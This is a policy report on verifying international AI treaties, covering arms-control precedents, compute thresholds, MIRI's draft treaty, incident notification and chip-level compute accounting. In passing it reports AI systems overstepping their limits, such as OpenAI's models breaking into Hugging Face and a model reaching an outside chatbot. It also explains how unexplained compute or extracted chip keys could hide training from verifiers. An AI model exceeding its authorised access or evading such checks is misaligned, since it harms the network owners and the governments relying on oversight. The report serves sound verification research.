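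The scanner wasn't fully working until March 1990, 21 months after the treaty took effect. That month Soviet officials, who had objected to the scanner's data storage and safety procedures, sent missiles out of the factory unscanned. The American secretary of state protested, and the two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the experts agreed on changes in five days and had the scanner running by the end of the month. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds that technical fixes work best when both parties want to avoid a political dispute.

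The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the American body responsible for the inspectors, but the treaty itself had no end date. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that Russia was secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence concluded that Russia tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one, and so developed the missile through tests that could each look lawful.

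This is the American account, which Russia has always denied. The United States first raised the matter in 2013, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* lists formal American findings of a violation every year from 2014 to 2018. In December 2018 Russia refused to let American inspectors examine the missile, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). The United States left the treaty in 2019.

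Later evidence supports the American charge. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who counted 23 launches of the 9M729 since August 2025, and a military source who said one flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Outside analysts thought photographs of the debris were consistent with the missile. A flight of that length in 2025 makes Russia's denials hard to believe, though it doesn't prove what the missile could do in 2014.

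The inspectors at Votkinsk probably wouldn't have caught the 9M729 even if they had stayed. They were watching a ballistic missile factory, and a different organisation, the Novator design bureau, developed the 9M729. Inspectors could similarly find no violations at a data center for years while its owner trained a forbidden model somewhere else. Inspecting gates is also less useful for AI, because inspectors could count the chips that enter and leave a building, but a finished model can be sent out over a network.

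### Iraq's second nuclear programme

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. But during the 1980s Iraq was secretly building a large programme to enrich uranium. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it rarely did, and it had little information about where to look.

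After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it in April 1991 to admit inspectors to any site they chose. That June, at a military base near Fallujah, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks leaving with parts of enrichment machines. A later team found documents that described the weapons programme. The inspections showed that a country's declaration can be correct while it hides a large programme. But they are a poor model for an agreement between rivals, because they required far more access than any undefeated great power would grant.

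In 1997 the IAEA's members approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it has to report more, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, normally at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA also makes much more use of satellite images and information from other governments to check a state's account of its whole nuclear industry. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but some of the most worrying ones haven't. Iran applied it provisionally for a few years and stopped in 2021.

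The wider declarations have a counterpart in AI. A verifier who knows about a country's chip purchases, power contracts and data-center construction can notice when they don't fit the training runs that the country reports. Particle sampling has no counterpart, because enrichment contaminates a building for years, even after cleaning, whereas a training run leaves records that the owner of the computers can erase. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on records that are made during training and that the host country can't alter later.

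### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The treaty bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so compliance depends heavily on what the work is for.

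The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some outside scientists found that believable, and the question stayed open until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

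An unverified promise can also leave the side that breaks it suspecting the other side of cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections it had no convincing way to show this.

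Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures wouldn't reliably expose cheating and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection is reasonable, because a fermenter that makes vaccine today can make a weapons agent next month, and a visit that finds nothing is weak evidence about the weeks before and after it. But even a modest chance of discovery can deter cheating, and rejecting the draft left the treaty with no routine inspections.

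Biology is probably the closest precedent for rules about how people use AI models. In both fields, the same equipment serves good and bad purposes, so much depends on intent, and small groups can do harm. Frontier training is easier to verify than biology because it needs thousands of specialised chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. That advantage disappears once somebody has the finished model. In both fields, a worker who knows what a project is for may be a better source than an inspector who can only see the equipment.

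### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that private industry can accept routine inspection. Its members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of them each year. Chemical companies helped shape the rules before governments signed. Inspectors can usually check that a plant isn't making a listed chemical without needing its commercial recipes. Companies also had a reason to want their governments to join, because the treaty restricts trade in some of these chemicals with states outside it.

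*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications with its members as a further incentive, much as the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry and the IAEA helps with nuclear energy. This might attract states with little AI of their own, but it would matter less to the United States or China, which already have the technology.

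By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

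Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, although it may shield unrelated secrets. The governing council of the OPCW, which implements the treaty, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of the council's members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW investigated Syria through special missions instead.

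*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that states don't invoke challenge inspections against violators with powerful patrons. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it can't be the whole explanation, because no member has requested one against an unprotected state either. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and can expect an accusation in return. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused will look innocent.

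Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This addresses the political problem well, but it requires a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a system checks 500 data centers every week and wrongly flags one check in 1,000. That would trigger 26 unnecessary inspections a year, and hosts would soon object. A sensible compromise would be for an alarm to trigger a request for records first, and an inspection only if the records didn't explain the activity.

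### CFC-11 in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which was widely used to make insulating foam. Governments report how much they produce, and by 2010 the reported figure for CFC-11 was close to zero everywhere. The protocol has no international inspectors who search factories, but scientists had been measuring CFC-11 in the air since the 1970s.

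Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a known rate, so scientists can calculate emissions from the yearly change in the total amount in the air. To use round figures for illustration, if sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year and the total falls by only 35,000, about 65,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Some of these emissions are lawful, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades.

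*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. It estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, which suggested new, unreported production. The global figures couldn't identify the country responsible. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from downwind stations in South Korea and Japan. Much of the rest remained unexplained, partly because many other regions have no station close enough to detect their emissions.

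The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. China's government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

China responded differently from Russia partly because the evidence was public and came from several groups of scientists whose methods anyone could examine. The accusation was also easier to accept because the violators were small private companies and the government gained almost nothing from their savings. A government whose leading AI company had secretly trained a more powerful model would be much more tempted to protect the company. Companies can also deceive their own governments, as Volkswagen did about diesel exhaust, so the evidence should let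 a government correct a violation without first admitting that it committed one.

Scientists could detect CFC-11 emissions from another country because the gas spread through the atmosphere. The traces of a training run don't spread this way, so evidence about AI will depend far more on the host country's cooperation than evidence about CFC-11 did.

### Patterns in 33 treaties

Seven cases are too few to show what is usual, but a larger sample is available. At a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, 47.4% of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such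 as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would mainly monitor computing continuously and use site visits as a backup. The practical argument is good, since ten states that all inspected one another would need 90 separate inspection arrangements, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda. The data support the conclusion less firmly. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use institutional inspectors. The figures also describe what negotiators chose and don't measure whether the inspectors caught anyone. Institutions may rely on remote monitoring because much of their work concerns nuclear material, which is easy to seal in a container and film.

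The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, forbids both interference with national technical means and concealment. Negotiators of an AI agreement therefore have a multilateral text to start from. Andersson Sundén and colleagues mistakenly infer that such protection would be new in a multilateral treaty, because all ten clauses in the data that forbid interference, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from two-party treaties.

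### Dual use, speed and private ownership

Chemical inspectors routinely deal with substances that have both military and civilian uses. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast with AI, which they think is harder to inspect because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The greater difficulty is that a dangerous AI capability may show up only after long testing, whereas inspectors can identify phosgene with an instrument. Rules about the quantity of compute avoid this problem, but they limit the danger only indirectly.

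Speed is a more serious difference. The dates in the older cases are approximate, but the gaps are long:

| Violation | Began, or became illegal | Outsiders had strong evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | early 1980s | 1991 | about 9 years |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | mid-2000s | 2013 | about 8 years |
| New CFC-11 production | about 2012 | 2018 | about 6 years |

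Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of six to 24 months, so even the shortest gap would cover at least three generations of models. The table leaves out violations that nobody discovered and any that inspections deterred. Detection can be much faster where instruments run continuously and somebody analyses the data at once. Seismic stations detected each of North Korea's nuclear tests within hours. The CFC-11 stations also ran continuously, but a slow change in the air took years to become distinguishable from ordinary variation.

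The rules also have to change quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the chemical treaty's protocols from 1997 still largely hold because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed. Even so, the members added the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's lists only in 2019, more than a year after one was used to poison a former Russian spy in England. The treaty had already banned their use as weapons, because it bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, but companies didn't have to declare them until the lists changed. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad ban with a list that a technical body can update, provided no single member can block the update.

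Private companies own most frontier AI, and the chemical treaty is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. It is a weaker precedent for protecting their secrets, because a chemical company can hide its recipe from an inspector looking for a nerve agent, but an AI company's most valuable secrets may be part of the evidence. AI companies can also outbid an inspectorate for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits most of its staff to seven years. An AI inspectorate would need higher salaries and longer contracts, and probably rules on how soon inspectors may work for companies they have inspected.

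According to Daley, some nuclear treaties worked partly because both superpowers accepted that neither could gain a decisive advantage. But if the leader in AI believes that a short lead could become permanent, it has little reason to accept even an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs, however good the inspectors are.

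## Choosing what to limit and who must take part

To be useful, an agreement has to limit something that leaves evidence inspectors can check before harm happens, such as a training run, a release, or the use of a model in research. The choice of what to limit affects how much protection the agreement gives, what each party has to give up, and which countries and companies need to join.

### From a safety aim to a checkable claim

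Suppose two governments want AI to develop slowly enough for people to stay in control of it. One danger is that companies hand AI research over to AI systems, which then build better AI researchers. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. The governments could promise to prevent a runaway acceleration, but they would have to define "runaway acceleration" before anyone could check that promise. Shih and colleagues describe this kind of work as turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims.

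*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the thresholds that three leading companies have set for automated AI research, includes one possible definition: a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. Applying this definition requires a capability score and a release date for each new model, and a trend measured over a fixed period. If the period kept moving forward, a steady acceleration would raise the trend too and might never count as a breach. The definition is clear but works too late, because no one could declare a breach until AI had made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months.

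A rule about how companies use their chips could work earlier. Amodo's newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests, for example, a claim that certain chips run only inference, not training. This would rule out experiments in which an AI system trains new models. But an AI system that designs algorithms or writes code also uses inference, so the claim could be true while the chips did much of the work that worried the governments.

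Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would address the danger more directly. A verifier would need to know when the company finished the model and when its researchers first used it. If a new generation normally takes four months, a 90-day wait could stretch that to seven months, or less if the company made good progress with its old model during the wait.

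### Six candidate rules

In this table, the cost of complying alone is what a party loses if it follows the rule and its rivals don't.

| Rule | Harm it reduces | How visible a breach is | Cost of complying alone | Secrets that checking exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Repeated accidents, and accidents that look like attacks | Visible if outsiders suffered, otherwise poor | Low: embarrassment and some hints to rivals | Weaknesses in the developer's systems |
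| Security standard for model files | Theft of a model, and its use without safeguards | Poor from outside; testers can probe the defences | Low to moderate, and the developer protects its own property | The layout of the defences |
| Tests before deployment | Use of a model with a dangerous ability that tests can find | Good for public releases, poor for internal use | Moderate: weeks or months of delay | What the model can do, and what the tests ask |
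| Limit on automating AI research | Progress too fast for safety work or other states to keep up | Poor, because it resembles ordinary internal use | High: slower research | Research methods and plans |
| Cap on training compute | Dangers that come with larger models | Good for large runs, but worse each year | High: rivals can train larger models | The number, location and workload of chips |
| Halt to development | Dangers from any model more capable than today's | Good for large runs, poor for research on algorithms | Highest: the loss of any lead | Training code, data and the work of researchers |

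The security standard is unusual because a company benefits from protecting its model files even if its rivals don't protect theirs. An agreement could still improve security, since a company on its own may not pay for defences that would stop a foreign intelligence service. Governments that hope to steal each other's models may be unenthusiastic. But several of the other rules depend on good security, because a thief can run a stolen model without testing it or training one.

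Tests can expose secrets on both sides. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that testing whether an AI can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive national security information. Joint safety research may also advance dangerous capabilities, help one rival more than the other, or let someone hide a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Two states could therefore agree on how to run a test and what counts as a pass, while each keeps its most dangerous test questions secret.

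A testing rule could start from existing reporting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have measures under which developers report what their systems can do. It adds that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

### The modest end: notice of serious incidents

The least demanding rule in the table requires states only to tell each other when something has gone badly wrong. A usable version might require states to give notice within 24 hours if an AI system exceeds its authorised limits and enters someone else's computer. The notice would describe the system, what it reached, and whether it was still running. If officials in state B find an AI agent from state A inside a hospital network, they need to know quickly whether it is an accident or an attack.

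The nuclear precedent came after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Soviet officials announced the accident two days later, only after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation. In September 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI incident releases no radiation for other countries to detect, but a victim may notice it. OpenAI would have struggled to hide its models' break-in at Hugging Face for long, because Hugging Face had its own records. OpenAI could more easily have kept quiet about the model that reached an outside chatbot in September.

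State B can partly check whether State A reports everything. If B learns independently of ten incidents in A, and A had reported eight of them, B can estimate A's reporting rate at about 80%. The true rate is probably lower, because A has more reason to report incidents that B could discover anyway. Harack and colleagues think an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks could be verified today, within political limits, but an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies would only "maybe" be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

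Notifications also have to reach people who understand them. The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it didn't continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from July 2026, argues that this was mainly because diplomats and security generalists staffed the channel, and that both countries still lacked institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. A notification rule should therefore name an office on each side that is always open and can order a company to shut a system down.

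Notification is a small burden, but it does almost nothing to slow a race. A more ambitious rule would give warning before a danger exists. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, considers a rule under which the United States and China would ban large training runs unless the state declares them in advance and allows monitoring. Both sides might want this if they expect development to continue, don't think a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and would lose more from an emergency mobilisation than they would gain from concealment.

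### The strict end: MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that considers human extinction a serious risk of AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which may take decades. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The draft limits compute instead:

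| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted training that uses more than 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
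| Running existing models | Allowed, under monitoring in large clusters |
| Research into more efficient general-purpose training, or better AI chips | Banned or monitored |

Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a forbidden model on a small unmonitored cluster would be slow. At that rate, the cluster would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks, so the cluster limit does much less to prevent further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

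Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main limit below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Verification would be extremely intrusive. Before a run that needs approval, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and could use only approved techniques. Inspectors couldn't take data away, but they could remember useful ideas. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe would be severe, although knowledge of frontier methods is worth less while neither side may use them. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible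 because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but think an uncontrolled race is more likely to concentrate power.

The draft also lets its governing council, initially the United States and China, limit annual production of AI chips. Such a limit would help with the problem in Gan's model, where growing computing capacity steadily shortens the time to respond to cheating.

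The case for accepting the draft's restrictions depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. A government that puts the chance far lower, or expects a short pause to be enough, would have little reason to give up so much. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist.

The draft also allows today's models to keep running, which assumes they are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. They warn that once a model can do so, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which is harder to verify. Models have improved considerably since then, so negotiators would need to reassess the risk before adopting this provision.

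Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's draft, and finds that only four specify compute thresholds. Their bans on training start at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. The two proposals with the 10²⁷ limit also cap the speed of computation, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take a developer more than three years at the lower speed and about four months at the higher one. A speed cap therefore gives other states time to respond to a breakout, which a cap on total compute cannot do once a cheat ignores it.

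### Why compute thresholds wear out

A compute threshold is a substitute for a limit on capability, and it becomes a worse one as algorithms and data improve. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years it needs

C₀ / kᵗ

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows the effect for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column again assumes chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice.

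| Annual fall | Share of the original compute needed after two years | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| Threefold | 1/9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| Sixfold | 1/36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| Sixtyfold | 1/3,600 | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

The drop in the number of chips a run needs is as serious as the drop in the threshold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. The run in the table would need only 100 chips after about five years at the threefold rate, three years at the sixfold rate, or 17 months at the sixtyfold rate. Faster chips would shorten these times.

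Estimates differ partly because some count only better training algorithms, which gives a lower figure than also counting better data and what developers learn from stronger models. The broader figure is more useful for a treaty, because a verifier needs to know what someone can build with a given amount of compute, whatever the reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 the same score on its capability index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier and trained with about eight times as much compute. One pair of models from different companies can't establish an annual rate, but a threshold between those two amounts of compute would have stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and not DeepSeek-R1, despite their equal scores.

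Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

Training-compute thresholds have other gaps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer can make a model more capable by letting it do more computation when it answers (inference), or train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main training. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and the California and New York laws (10²⁶ FLOP) apply to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold rules it examines attaches an obligation to inference.

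### How to revise a threshold

The simplest answer is a schedule that cuts the limit to a third of its previous level every January unless the parties agree otherwise. This is predictable, but it can't adjust to a sudden advance.

MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a compute limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A country that had found a more efficient training method could therefore veto a lower limit and return to the old limit. It would be safer to keep the lower limit until both countries agreed to raise it. They would probably accept this only if a single emergency change could lower the limit by no more than, say, a factor of three. Otherwise, each might fear that the other would use the technical body to shut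 down its industry.

Another approach is to use compute only to decide which models need a closer look. *Beyond Training* supports thresholds as this kind of first screen. The parties could set the threshold low and use a capability test to decide whether a developer may deploy a model above it. Mistakes in setting the threshold would then do less harm, but this approach requires more testing and does not control the dangers of training itself.

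MIRI's research ban is meant to stop developers from finding ways to train equally strong models with less compute. Without it, the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might soon allow models as strong as those it was meant to exclude. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer could match that model within the limit by September 2026, or by March 2027 if it falls threefold a year.

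### The states and companies that must join

Two states are enough for a notification rule, but stricter rules need more members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both countries therefore have to join any agreement that limits development, and an agreement meant to last for decades would need nearly every country.

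A cap on compute also needs cooperation from the countries that supply the chips, even if they have no leading AI company. TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips there. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and two or three companies, mainly in South Korea, dominate the specialised memory. Cooperation from these places would let the parties count new chips as they leave the factory, but it wouldn't be enough without China, which is developing its own supply chain.

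China would object to Taiwan signing as a state. MIRI's draft suggests following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Countries that rent data-center capacity to foreign developers would also have to join, or at least apply the same rules. Members can offer monitored access to chips to persuade countries to join, and put pressure on those that refuse.

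Each leading company needs a legal duty to follow the treaty, though it doesn't need to sign it. Leaving one out could undo much of the benefit, because in Gan's model the companies that didn't slow down kept racing. Companies should also help draft the treaty's definitions, because they know how developers count their compute and when staff start using a new model. Chemical producers helped draft the definitions for the chemical weapons treaty.

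### What open-weight publishers can undo

Publishers of open-weight models are easy to overlook because many of them are behind the frontier and use less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the thresholds in the European and American laws. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk didn't appear to cover open-weight models either.

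Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag may be longer in cyber capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and like one released just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks by October 2026.

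These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, argues that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

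Suppose the members of an agreement first reach a dangerous cyber capability in January and agree in March to withhold it. If open-weight publishers outside the agreement are four to seven months behind, one of them will release an equivalent model between May and August. The agreement will have delayed the capability's release by two to five months. The delay might be longer if the publishers had been learning from the leaders' models and could no longer do so. If that doubled their lag, as it does for the follower in Gan's main example, the delay would be six to 12 months.

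A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix software. After that, the capability is permanently available, and users can remove the safeguards. It also soon becomes cheap to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

An agreement that needs to hold a capability back for longer has to include these publishers, but it needn't ban all open-weight models. Researchers use them to study safety, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models. A sensible rule would require publishers to test a model with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the weights only if it showed a capability the parties had agreed was dangerous.

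Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM. China could therefore use its own law to bring these companies into an agreement, as the United States could with American publishers. The length of the delay would then depend on the next developer outside the two countries, which by MIRI's estimate might extend it from months to a couple of years. China would probably want something in return, since its companies compete partly by giving their models away.

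## Verifying chips, training and model use

Whichever of these rules the parties adopt, the verifier first finds and counts the chips, then accounts for how they were used, then checks samples of the declared work, and finally searches for undeclared sites.

### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of looking for data centers, because several sites may train one model together and only a few companies make the chips. Each party would declare its chips. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. This could start immediately if the hosts let inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as usable now, but inspections take a lot of labour and don't show what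 happens between visits. The verifier would track new chips from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored site.

Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It has matched 15% to particular data centers, though it looked only for large ones. Investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Even an inventory that found 99% of the world's chips would miss about 200,000, enough for 20 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

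A chip could also help prove its location. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers at known places send messages to the chip and time its signed replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the chip's secret signing key, because anyone who extracted it could reply from another machine. Today's chips probably don't protect their keys well enough to prevent this.

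### Accounting for what the chips did

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The operator keeps a register of every job, listing the chips it used, the time it took and the code it ran. The verifier adds up the computation used by these jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator passes if the computation left unexplained is too small for a violation.

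An error of 2% could hide about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, as much as 2,000 chips could perform in secret. The hidden computation would reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in two weeks and 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months. If a country had ten such sites, the same error would hide 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks. An agreement should therefore limit unexplained computation in FLOP, not as a percentage. Keeping it below 10²⁴ FLOP a year at this one site would require an error of no more than 0.08%.

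The 40% figure is itself a source of error. If the chips actually achieve 44%, they finish the declared work in 91% of the month and can perform another 10²⁵ FLOP in the remaining time. Estimating the best performance that a given job could achieve is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

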